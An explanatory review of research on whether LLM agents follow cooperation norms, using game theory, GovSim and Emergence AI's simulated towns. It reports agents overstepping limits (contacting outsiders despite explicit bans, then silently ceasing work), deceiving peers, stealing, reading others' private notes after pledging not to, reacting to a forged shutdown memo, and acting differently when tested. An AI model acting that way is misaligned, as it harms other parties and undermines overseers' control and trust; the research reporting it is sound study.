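The best-known test of a prompted norm is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they catch what they like and then talk, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit. If the stock is *h* and the agents take *x* in total, the stock doesn't shrink as long as

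2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*

so they can safely take half of it. When the lake is full, that is 10 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is finished. The other two scenarios, a pasture and a river, follow the same arithmetic. The most successful of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53% of its runs.

Piatti and colleagues then added one line to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This applied universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent harvested 29 more units.

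This is weaker evidence for a moral norm than it seems, because the line also gave the agents the safe harvest amount, which many of them couldn't calculate. In a separate test, the models that were better at working out this amount from their beliefs about the others' harvests also sustained the resource longer (*R*² = 0.82). An agent that cared only about its own long-run catch could have used the number just as well.

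A universalising question that doesn't supply the answer can go badly wrong. The one from Pires and colleagues led Llama 3.1 8B to condemn every donor. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested later models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The agents often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff. A newer model can probably calculate the safe catch by itself, but it may not limit itself to that amount.

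The exact wording of a norm also matters, and adding text doesn't always make it more effective. In Abdullah X's test with the confidential file, agents given a detailed rule never attempted a forbidden transfer, but agents given a detailed rule plus the file's original permission broke the rule in 7 of 384 episodes.

### Does a stated norm fade?

Neither experiment shows whether an agent still follows a norm that it reads only once, at the start of a negotiation that runs to hundreds of messages. Abdullah X's episodes last at most six actions. GovSim runs for longer, but the line stating the safe amount has to be updated as the stock changes. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes agents as receiving this line when they decide how much to harvest.

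There is indirect evidence that text given at the start of an interaction loses influence as events accumulate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Before the first round, each model was told that its opponent was cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. The researchers conclude that this description shaped the newer models' early decisions, and that the opponent's actual moves mattered more as the game went on.

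It makes sense to discount an old description when better evidence arrives, but a norm of restraint is just as binding when a rival hoards. Models may not make this distinction. In experiments on group favouritism, Chen found that agents largely conform to what they have seen their group do, so a norm may well stop influencing them if the record contradicts it every week.

Experience can also override dispositions from training. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put two GPT-4o agents in a public goods game with two o1 agents. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time at first, but after ten rounds the group's cooperation rate was below 50%. GPT-4o was responding to a record of free-riding, with no change to its weights.

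The haulier can guard against fading by printing the norm on the booking form, so that each agent reads it when deciding. A retailer can do the same by having its software insert the instruction before every booking.

### Training a norm with a reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, which appeared at a 2025 conference, trained norms into Gemma2-2b, a very small Google model. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and after each move a formula gave it a reward. The training algorithm then made highly rewarded moves more likely. One formula enforced a rule against betraying a cooperator:

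*r* = −3 if the model defects after the other player cooperated, and 0 otherwise

Another rewarded total welfare, where *u* is a player's payoff in the game:

*r* = *u*(own) + *u*(other)

Training with these formulas can produce different behaviour. In the retailers' game, a lone hoarder and its victim get a combined 12, while two modest firms get only 10, so under the welfare reward an agent facing a modest rival would earn more by hoarding. The rule would penalise the agent for this, but not for hoarding against a rival that had hoarded the week before. Someone who wants to train restraint has to use the game's payoffs to check which behaviour the formula rewards.

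Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four games they hadn't seen in training: the stag hunt, Chicken and two coordination games. Some of the moral strategies carried over. The researchers could also take a model trained to be selfish and train it out of that behavior.

Two results suggest that the models learned something narrower than a norm. The model trained on welfare cooperated even where this lowered total welfare, so it seems to have learned to prefer a certain move rather than to compare outcomes. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the words for the two moves, behaviour changed, which suggests that some of what was learned depended on the words themselves. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might show restraint on the booking form it trained on but start hoarding when the form is redesigned.

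Fine-tuning uses a payoff to instil a norm. During training, the penalty of 3 acts on the model as a fine acts on a payoff maximiser. After training, the penalty no longer applies and only the habit remains, so fine-tuning doesn't change payoffs in the way a fine does.

### Other ways to train for cooperation

Training can also work by example. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* calculated the best moves in a sequential prisoner's dilemma for each type of agent and trained GPT-4o to imitate them, with 400 examples per type. The moral type comes from *homo moralis*, an economic theory that expresses universalisation as a formula. Such an agent gives weight 1 − κ to the payoff it will actually get and weight κ to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does.

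In the retailers' game, hoarding against a modest rival is then worth 10(1 − κ) + 3κ = 10 − 7κ, compared with 5 for restraint, so restraint is better once κ exceeds 5/7. Against a rival that hoards, restraint is worth 2(1 − κ) + 5κ = 2 + 3κ and hoarding is worth 3, so restraint is better once κ exceeds 1/3. Adding a little morality of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee any cooperation. An agent with a κ of one half would hoard against a modest rival and show restraint towards a hoarder, which a haulier wouldn't want.

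*MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a model's moral reasoning. After 150 training steps, one model leaned clearly towards utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone, and another towards reasoning from duties and rules. Both shifts also appeared on dilemmas outside the training set. Training for virtue ethics failed, apparently because the original model already leaned that way and the reward had little to add. The tests used written dilemmas with no opponent, so they show that a way of reasoning can carry over to new dilemmas, but not that it would survive a rival that exploits it. The seed agents of Hsing and colleagues did interact with others, and they stayed cooperative in unfamiliar stories.

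### What training for reasoning does to cooperation

Training for some other purpose can also change how cooperative a model is. Li and Shirado compared conventional models with reasoning versions from the same developers. Each model played single-round games 100 times. The table shows how many times each cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
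|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The o1 model was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish someone who had wronged a third party (59 times in 100, compared with 98). For DeepSeek and Claude, reasoning increased punishment in some games and reduced it in others.

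The first three rows compare separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The last row compares one model with its thinking feature off and on, and the drop is small. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason by splitting the decision into steps, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last one was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so a list like that adds a goal as well as time to think.

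The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models hasn't held up in this simple form. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas whether or not they reason, so switching reasoning off no longer restores cooperation. Wang and Zhang's voting problem is a partial exception. In repeated games, newer reasoning models cooperate about as much as older conventional ones. De Melo and colleagues measured cooperation rates of 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3. Among the three older models they tested, rates ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

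The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and in 18% with opponents that tried to exploit them. They also understood the game better. In a control game where cooperating always gives the higher payoff, the older models cooperated about 60% of the time and the newer ones always did. Some of what looked like greed or generosity in the older models may therefore have been confusion.

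A payoff maximiser can have good reason to cooperate while more rounds remain, so the last round is a better test of whether a model is disposed to cooperate. Against generous opponents, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini cooperated if it had read that the opponent was cooperative, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the opponent's facial expressions. A rival that knows which model it faces could use this to decide when to defect.

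De Melo and colleagues didn't replicate Li and Shirado's experiment. They had the models play against opponents that followed fixed scripts, and their newer models differ from the older ones in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. They also asked the newer models to explain every move, but not the older ones in the main runs.

### What developers intend and what others can check

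Developers publish documents about how their models should treat people and agents the models don't work for. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests, and to treat instructions from parties who aren't its principals as information rather than orders. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions in tool outputs have no authority by default, and another firm's messages will often reach an agent through tool outputs.

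These are statements of intent, not evidence of how the models behave. They also don't resolve the social dilemma, since a purchasing agent could be honest with its rival and still hoard.

An agent's behaviour is hard to check from outside. The haulier can't read a retailer's prompt and may not know which model the retailer uses. If it does know, it can test the model, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points to evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. Small changes in presentation can also affect how models behave. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) cites a study in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

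### Training agents to follow local norms

No developer can train a model on every haulier's booking rules, and no prompt author can foresee every situation. One way to combine the two methods is to train the model to find out which norms apply in any setting and follow them, while the setting supplies the norms themselves. The haulier could then change its rules without waiting for a new model.

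The Cooperative AI Foundation separates two things that steering agents through norms requires. Normative competence is the capacity to perceive and reason about existing norms, and normative compliance is the tendency to follow them. An agent can have the first without the second, and would then know which rules it can safely break. The foundation also suggests distinguishing agents that comply to avoid the consequences of breaking a norm from agents that comply without weighing those consequences.

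The normative module in Sarkar and colleagues' farming village was an early form of the first ability. But the module was outside the model, and the newcomer lost nothing by obeying, so the experiment doesn't show whether training could produce an agent that learns a norm and keeps following it when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage.

Such an agent would also need some norms that no local custom can override. If it copied whatever its neighbours do, it would learn to pad its bookings where everybody pads them, or to divide a market where the other sellers already do so. It would be easy to deceive, too, because anyone can post a message claiming that members always share their price lists. The developers' advice to treat outsiders' instructions as information helps here, because an agent can take the haulier's notice as evidence of a norm and then check whether other customers follow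 it.

The haulier could test for this disposition by running one model in several simulated booking systems with different rules. In one, customers may book only their forecast, and in another they may book extra but must release it by noon. A competent agent would adapt to each set of rules. The haulier could then switch off the booking log, tell the agents it is off, and repeat the test to see which ones comply only when somebody can catch them.

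## Can agents that ignore the norms take over or corrupt the population?

The haulier's customers form a mixed population, meaning a group of agents that differ in model, instructions or principal. Even if most of them follow a norm against hoarding, the norm could collapse. A few firms might run payoff maximisers and earn more than their rivals, who then copy them. Agents that book modestly might start hoarding after dealing with hoarders. Or somebody might use false messages to trick well-behaved agents into doing harm.

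Copying, corruption and manipulation call for different defences. Copying happens when firms replace their agents, so it depends on what each kind of agent earns. Corruption changes how existing agents behave. Manipulation can work even if every agent remains committed to the norm.

### When hoarding pays and firms copy it

Replicator dynamics is the standard model of how strategies spread through success. Biologists first used it for inherited traits, but it also fits firms that switch to whichever purchasing agent has been earning the most. A strategy that earns more than the average gains share, and one that earns less loses it. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, *f* is what it earns and *f̄* is the average over all strategies, the share changes at the rate

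*x*(*f* − *f̄*)

Suppose the haulier's customers meet in random pairs and play the retailers' game once per meeting. A share *x* of the agents always book modestly, and the rest always hoard. A modest agent earns 5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 3*x* on average, while a hoarder earns 10*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 + 7*x*. The hoarder earns 1 + 4*x* more, which is positive for every *x*, so unconditional cooperators always lose ground.

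Cooperation can decline quickly. Suppose that at each step a strategy's share is multiplied by its payoff divided by the average payoff. A population that starts with 90% cooperators then has 82% after one step, 70% after two, 55% after three and 39% after four. Eventually everybody hoards and earns 3. Cooperation also declined in Tewolde and colleagues' simulated selection among real models when no mechanism rewarded it.

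Norm followers do better if they are choosy. Suppose they book modestly only with agents that they take for fellow followers, and hoard against everyone else. They always recognise one another, but they mistake a maximiser for a follower with probability *e*. The average payoffs are then:

- 5 for a follower that meets a follower;
- 3 − *e* for a follower that meets a maximiser, since it usually gets 3 but gets 2 when it is fooled;
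- 3 + 7*e* for a maximiser that meets a follower, since it usually gets 3 but gets 10 when it fools the other;
- 3 for a maximiser that meets a maximiser.

If followers make up a share *x* of the population, they earn 5*x* + (3 − *e*)(1 − *x*) and maximisers earn (3 + 7*e*)*x* + 3(1 − *x*). As long as *e* is below 1/3, followers earn more when

*x* > *e*/(2 − 6*e*)

Above this share followers take over, and below it they die out.

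| Chance of mistaking a maximiser for a follower | Share that followers need | What a lone maximiser earns among followers, who earn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 3.35 |
| 10% | 7% | 3.70 |
| 20% | 25% | 4.40 |
| 25% | 50% | 4.75 |
| 30% | No share is enough | 5.10 |

The limit is *e* = 2/7, or about 29%. Above it, a maximiser earns more than 5 even when everyone else follows the norm, so it can invade the population.

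This calculation assumes that the population is large enough for luck not to matter, that firms can see which agents earn the most, and that agents meet at random. If followers deal with each other more often than they would by chance, as members of a shippers' association might, they can start growing from a much smaller group. At *e* = 0.25, even a tiny group of followers can grow if just over 11% of each member's dealings are with other followers.

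Followers in this model also never mistake one another for maximisers, which favours them. If two followers fail to recognise each other with probability *d*, and both then hoard, the share followers need rises to *e*/(2 − 2*d* − 6*e*). At *e* = 0.2, a *d* of 0.2 raises it from 25% to 50%.

The least realistic assumption is that *e* stays fixed. A maximiser earns more when it fools followers more often, so selection for high earners also favours good disguises. Followers that miss one in ten of today's maximisers are safe for now, but they will no longer be safe if somebody builds a maximiser that they miss a third of the time.

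### When norm followers deal with violators

A follower that hoards against a known hoarder is still following its own rule. It would be corrupted only if it went on to hoard against other followers. Experiments often measure only whether cooperation fell, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

The report that Claude agents committed crimes when placed among badly behaved agents has this problem, among others. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built by the researchers' employer, Emergence AI, which develops AI agents. Five copies of the town ran for 15 days with ten agents each. Every copy had the same roles, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, and the same starting resources. The agents had to keep earning energy to survive, and they could pass new laws with 70% of the vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception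 and hoarding, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and burning down buildings.

In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, and the fifth town mixed all four models. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
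| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they neglected to earn energy, and the Grok town collapsed in about four days. According to the blog post, the Claude agents in the mixed town "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Donmez (2026) repeated the claim in a news report but didn't say how many offences there were.

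Akkil and colleagues' breakdown shows that the mixed town's two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, which were two thefts and one act of violence. The breakdown doesn't cover intimidation, so it can't be used to check that part of the claim. It also adds up to 237 crimes for the whole town instead of 352. The next table gives crimes as a share of each model's actions.

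| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The largest change by far was that Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often among other models as among themselves. Akkil and colleagues think more law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents, but a simpler explanation is that an agent surrounded by nine other Grok agents has more chances to fight. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes.

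The Claude town had no crime, but it had more confirmed deceptions than any other town. The researchers checked agents' claims against the town's records and confirmed 18 deceptions there. Typically an agent told its peers that it had run out of credits and begged for one while still holding some. In the mixed town they confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents, so by this measure the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town than in their own.

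None of this is strong evidence in either direction. The company ran each version several times but published figures for only one representative run of each. It says the overall pattern held across runs, and it makes no causal claims about the models. The mixed town also differed from the Claude town in more than the neighbours' norms. Agents there were more likely to lose their credits to a thief, so they might steal just to survive.

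The mixed town offers a hint about takeover, since two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown but didn't come to dominate. One of them, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The two Claude agents appear to have been among the three survivors. The number of crimes stopped rising when seven agents had died, so the later calm doesn't show that the survivors had restored order.

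Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that a few defectors can reduce cooperation. Cooperation dropped when Li and Shirado grouped GPT-4o with o1 agents, but this could be self-protection, because an agent in a public goods game can't withhold contributions from free-riders without also withholding them from everyone else. In Hsing and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained to argue for defection persuaded its teammates to change their votes, which is closer to corruption.

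A better test would take agents that had spent ten rounds with hoarders and put them in a new group of only followers. Agents that had only been protecting themselves should soon go back to booking modestly, while corrupted ones would keep hoarding. The experimenter should run the test both with and without the record of the earlier rounds, because anything an agent has picked up from the hoarders is in its context or stored memories and can be deleted.

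Bad conduct can also spread when agents learn it from one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, likens the cheating in DeepMind's swarm of mathematical agents to a flash crash, because it spread suddenly once some agents had learned how to cheat. Replicator dynamics would not capture this, because no agent had to be replaced by a more successful one.

### When false messages steer the followers

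An agent can do harm without any change in its values if somebody deceives it. For example, they might forge a notice from the haulier to convince customers that a rival has been hoarding all month. Agents that punish hoarders would then punish an innocent firm because they follow the norm.

Emergence AI tested manipulation in a second study, which began in June 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the study used eight towns, again with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used a mix of models. The researchers first sent the agents malicious messages over several days. The Grok town had already died out, but in each of the other seven, agents recognised the danger and warned their neighbours.

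Some agents engaged with the malicious content even after recognising it, and some saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information. One went back to it about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) adds that one agent in the Gemini town copied the attacker's style to get money from its neighbours, so agents could encounter the fraud without seeing the original message. No town removed what the attack had left behind.

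On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo in the name of the town's administration, saying that human lawmakers were about to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. No town checked the claim before acting on it. The Gemini town took 78 minutes to pass its first constitutional amendment in response, and later voted to dissolve its bank.

Publishing a correction did not stop agents from repeating the false claim. An agent in the DeepSeek town published a rebuttal after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days, according to Qubit, the town's agents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times. The agent that had published the rebuttal made 56 of those references. The Claude town took two days to issue its own rebuttal. For the haulier, a correction on the notice board isn't enough if agents have already saved the false claim. Their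 owners would have to find and remove it, or the haulier would have to repeat the correction wherever agents make bookings.

The researchers ran each of these towns only once, so the results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often. Qubit points out that the company also sells services built on the idea that safety should come from the system around an agent instead of the agent's judgement. The study's main conclusion supports that idea. But the gap between recognising an attack and resisting it matters even if it is rare, because one agent that fails to resist can pass the content on.

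Evidence from outside simulated towns is still mostly anecdotal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes sixteen case studies of live agents over three weeks in February 2026. It classes eight of the cases as harmful and four as defensive. The cases include impersonation and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. Case studies like these can show that a weakness exists, but not how a group with one deceptive member compares with the same group without it.

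### What each defence costs

Better recognition lowers *e*, and the table above shows how much that can help. But an agent's statements about itself are a poor basis for recognition. On the thirteenth day of the second study, the researchers gave each surviving town a tool for searching other agents' private notes and told the agents that it came from a hack. One agent in the Qwen town declared that integrity mattered more to it than looking, then looked six times. An agent in the GPT town posted a similar pledge, and nobody in that town read anyone else's notes. A reader couldn't have told from the pledges which agent would keep its word. Records of past conduct are a better guide, as long as an agent can't escape them by changing its name.

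Stricter checks also turn away more honest firms. Suppose the haulier's customers can choose between a lenient check, which misses 20% of maximisers and never rejects a follower, and a strict one, which misses 10% but wrongly causes a rejection in 30% of meetings between followers. Under the strict check, followers can spread once they make up 12.5% of the population, instead of 25%. But once everyone is a follower, they earn 4.4 on average under the strict check, instead of 5. An association might therefore sensibly start with the strict check and relax it as hoarding becomes rare.

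Checking shouldn't stop completely, even when no maximisers are left. An agent that cooperates with everybody then earns as much as one that checks first, without the trouble of checking, so firms will be tempted to drop the check. With *e* at 0.1, a newly arrived maximiser earns 3.7 from each customer that checks and 10 from each that doesn't, so it does better than the followers' 5 once about 21% of customers have stopped checking. Checking therefore has the same second-order free-rider problem as punishing.

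Exclusion stops a known hoarder from finding victims, but agents can also use it against each other. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in the second study accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to eliminate one of their peers. A shippers' association that can expel members by vote needs a rule about evidence and a way to appeal, but both take time, and a real hoarder can carry on in the meantime. The haulier also loses a customer with each expulsion.

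A temporary exclusion limits the damage from mistakes. Two retailers' agents might hoard against each other for a few weeks after an offence and then start afresh. As with a bad reputation, three weeks are enough to cancel the gain from hoarding once if the partner notices every offence. If the partner notices only a fraction *q* of them, the punishment has to last more than 2.5/*q* weeks, which means at least six weeks when half go unnoticed.

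Each firm loses 2 for every week of punishment, whether or not the accused did anything wrong, so an innocent retailer loses 6 if it is falsely accused and punished for three weeks, and 12 if the punishment lasts six. When monitoring is poor, the innocent firms that forgiveness is supposed to protect lose more, because the punishment has to be long enough to deter offenders who usually get away with it.

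Enforcement by the haulier can make up for imperfect recognition, even with a fine too small to deter hoarding by itself. Suppose an agent expects to pay 2 each time it hoards against a partner that booked modestly. A maximiser would still hoard, since 10 − 2 is more than 5. But at *e* = 0.25 the share of the population that followers need falls from 50% to 25%, and a population of followers can resist invasion until *e* reaches 0.4 instead of 2/7. To charge this fine, the haulier has to establish who hoarded first, because a fine on all hoarding would also penalise followers defending themselves.

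Akkil and colleagues favour making the worst actions impossible, which is called regimentation. In their town, software lets an agent vote only at the town hall, whatever the agent thinks or claims. The same kind of check could reject a booking above a firm's forecast, or refuse to pay an account that nobody has verified. Regimentation protects against manipulated agents as well as selfish ones, because it doesn't depend on an agent's judgement. But it works only on platforms that somebody controls, and only for actions the designer thought to check. It would also block a retailer that has a good reason to exceed its forecast.

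Agents may also respond to a restriction in ways the designer did not intend. Inc. Russia reports that the agents in the second study's Claude town decided on their own that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They set up public channels and got replies from four real people. They continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed off the means of contact, the agents concluded that working towards their goal was now pointless. They took a collective vow of silence and exchanged about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions told them to keep working.

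## Why would people with different interests deploy norm-following agents?

Norm-following purchasing agents can avoid the prisoner's dilemma between themselves, but the people who choose an agent for each retailer still face it. Suppose a firm can send either a norm follower that always books modestly or a payoff maximiser that always hoards. The choice of agent then has the same payoffs as the original dilemma, so each firm does better by sending a maximiser, whatever its rival sends.

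*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates the agent game, which contains the payoffs the agents pursue, from the principal game, which contains the payoffs their principals receive from the same moves. Giving an agent a norm changes only the agent game. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Here, a retailer gains most from a maximiser when its rivals use norm followers, so the temptation to use a maximiser grows as norm followers spread.

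### When the other side can see which agent it faces

A retailer can gain from sending a restrained agent if its rival can recognise the agent and responds in kind. The choosy norm followers described earlier hoard against everyone except each other. If recognition is perfect, a retailer that sends one never does worse than it would with a maximiser, and it does better whenever its rival sends one too. This only works if maximisers can't often pass for followers.

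*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies the most transparent case, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Nobody can tell how a language model will behave by reading its weights, so a retailer would need a certificate from someone who had tested the agent. The Agent2Agent protocol requires each agent to publish an "Agent Card" with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

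Even perfect visibility may be only a temporary solution, according to a mathematical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026). In the model, people choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which leaves the decision to its user. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation and so prefer to cooperate if the other side will. Everyone can see which AI the other person uses, but not whether that person is selfish.

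With the retailers' payoffs and an extra benefit of 6, a conditional cooperator values mutual restraint at 11 and hoarding against a modest rival at 10. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, restraint without the moral AI is worth at best 11*x* + 2(1 − *x*), and hoarding is worth 10*x* + 3(1 − *x*). Restraint therefore makes sense only if *x* is at least one half, and everyone hoards if *x* is lower.

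Suppose one conditional cooperator sends the moral AI. Other conditional cooperators hold back too, because they can see that restraint is safe. The sender gets 2 + 9*x* instead of the 3 it would get from mutual hoarding, so it gains when *x* exceeds 1/9. The moral AI can therefore produce some cooperation in a population with too few cooperative people to achieve it otherwise.

Selfish people can also see the moral AI, and they hoard against it. They earn 10 in money from each such meeting, while the AI's user earns 2. Ao and Wu assume that types that earn more become more common, so conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody wants the moral AI. The population can end up with fewer conditional cooperators than if the moral AI had never existed.

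This decline stops sooner if people often can't see which AI they face, because they give up the moral AI earlier. It goes further if the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, because the AI then stays attractive for longer. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, in one equilibrium everyone adopts the moral AI, including selfish people, and conditional cooperators lose nothing. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. The model describes slow changes in what people want, but a firm could replace its agent within hours.

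A certificate also can't guarantee that the principal is honest with its agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies users who can misreport their circumstances to the learning algorithms that play for them. A retailer could send a certified agent that never books more than the firm's forecast, but give it an inflated forecast.

### Entry conditions and liability

The haulier could admit only agents certified to follow the norm, so that customers wouldn't have to check each other's agents. A retailer that left for a haulier without this condition would mostly meet other hoarders and earn 3 instead of 5, so the condition might even attract customers. But a firm could keep its certified agent and have an employee book extra slots by phone, so the haulier would need to apply the rule to every booking, whoever makes it. A haulier that is short of work and has many competitors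 may not dare to turn away a large customer.

Liability would make a principal pay for the harm its agent does. In this game, compensating the victim for its loss wouldn't be enough to deter hoarding. An agent that hoards against a modest rival gets 10 instead of the 5 it would get from restraint, and leaves the rival 3 worse off. After paying 3 in damages, it still has 7. Damages would have to exceed the hoarder's gain of 5 to make restraint the better choice.

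The victim would also have to prove its case. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents of different principals fail together, the causes may cross boundaries, so that no single party can fully observe them. The law may also lack the rule the victim needs. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded for real people, concludes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That is too sweeping for agency in general, since the law has long defined what an agent owes its principal, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes. But a firm that loses its slots to a hoarder needs a rule about what the agent owes other people.

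### A few developers with many customers

If most retailers' agents run on a few models, persuading the developers of those models could be enough to spread a norm. A developer can train the norm into a model and reach all its customers, without convincing each one that restraint is profitable.

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, asked when a developer would want to deploy norm-following agents. In their model, each developer instructs many clients, who meet at random, and tries to get the best total result for its own clients. In one example, two cooperators lose 2 each and two defectors lose 4 each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One developer serves 90% of clients and the other serves 10%. The large developer tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet one another, and two of them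 lose a total of 4 if both cooperate, compared with 5 if one exploits the other.

The small developer tells its clients to defect, since they mostly meet cooperators. Its clients lose 0.4 on average, while the large developer's clients lose 2.3. Clients in this model don't switch developers, but real customers who noticed the difference would have a reason to.

The large developer's reasoning also fails for the retailers. Two retailers that both book modestly earn 10 in total, but a hoarder and a modest rival earn 12. If a developer has 90% of the market and outsiders always hoard, its clients would average 4.7 each if they all held back. They would average 5.65 if the developer could assign them different roles, for example by telling whichever firm is listed first to hoard. Serving nearly everyone gives a developer a reason to coordinate its clients, but not necessarily to make them all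 hold back.

Developers can cooperate more when they compete over a long period. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient developers can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could guarantee alone, even though clients never learn which model advised their opponents. These outcomes include mutual cooperation, but also many worse ones. The proof assumes that developers care about all their clients together, whereas today's models are typically optimised to help one user at a time.

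A norm can also lose its influence when another developer offers an alternative. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) treats the choice of an AI delegate as a game and solves it separately for each set of available models. If all but one developer were persuaded to offer only norm-following agents, retailers could still get maximisers from the remaining developer, which might benefit greatly from being the only supplier.

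### What happens if everyone else's AI has to cooperate

Instead of persuading people, a government could require AI agents to cooperate. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated this and two alternatives in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, Christoph Adami of Michigan State University led the work, which was published in *npj Complexity*.

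The simulation had 1,024 players, who met in groups of five. Each could pay 1 into a pot, which the simulation multiplied by *r* and divided equally among the group. A player got back *r*/5 of its own contribution, so contributing was in its own interest only if *r* was at least 5. AI agents replaced a share ρ of each player's four neighbours. Over 10,000 generations, higher-earning strategies spread.

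When the AI agents always had to cooperate, total cooperation rose only in proportion to their number. The players behaved as before, because a player gains the same amount by keeping their money no matter how many others pay. When players could decide how the AI agents around them behaved, they made the agents cooperate and kept their own money.

The third policy worked. AI agents copied the player in the middle of their group, so a player that paid in could expect 4ρ neighbours to do so as well because of its choice. Its contribution then brought back *r*(1 + 4ρ)/5. For a player with *k* neighbours, paying in becomes worthwhile when

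*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(ρ*k* + 1)

With no AI agents, *r* has to be at least 5. If half the neighbours are AI agents, 1.67 is enough, and if all of them are, 1 is enough. Adami concludes that it may be better to be "an actor that will stand firm against a bad actor" than to be good unconditionally.

The finding about player control comes from a simulation in which a player controlled its neighbours, and they paid their own contributions. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who programs other cars to give way. Players unsurprisingly accepted the free help, but the simulation did not test what happens when people send AI agents to act for them. The mimicking agents also copied each player perfectly and had no principals who would lose money when they contributed. The model therefore shows why agents that respond to others' conduct encourage cooperation, but not why anyone would buy one.

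People sometimes choose norm-following agents. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants chose one of five simple agents to play for them. Some always contributed, one never did, and others responded to the rest of the group. The agents had letters instead of descriptive names, so participants could not choose one because its name sounded generous. Delegation increased cooperation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person.

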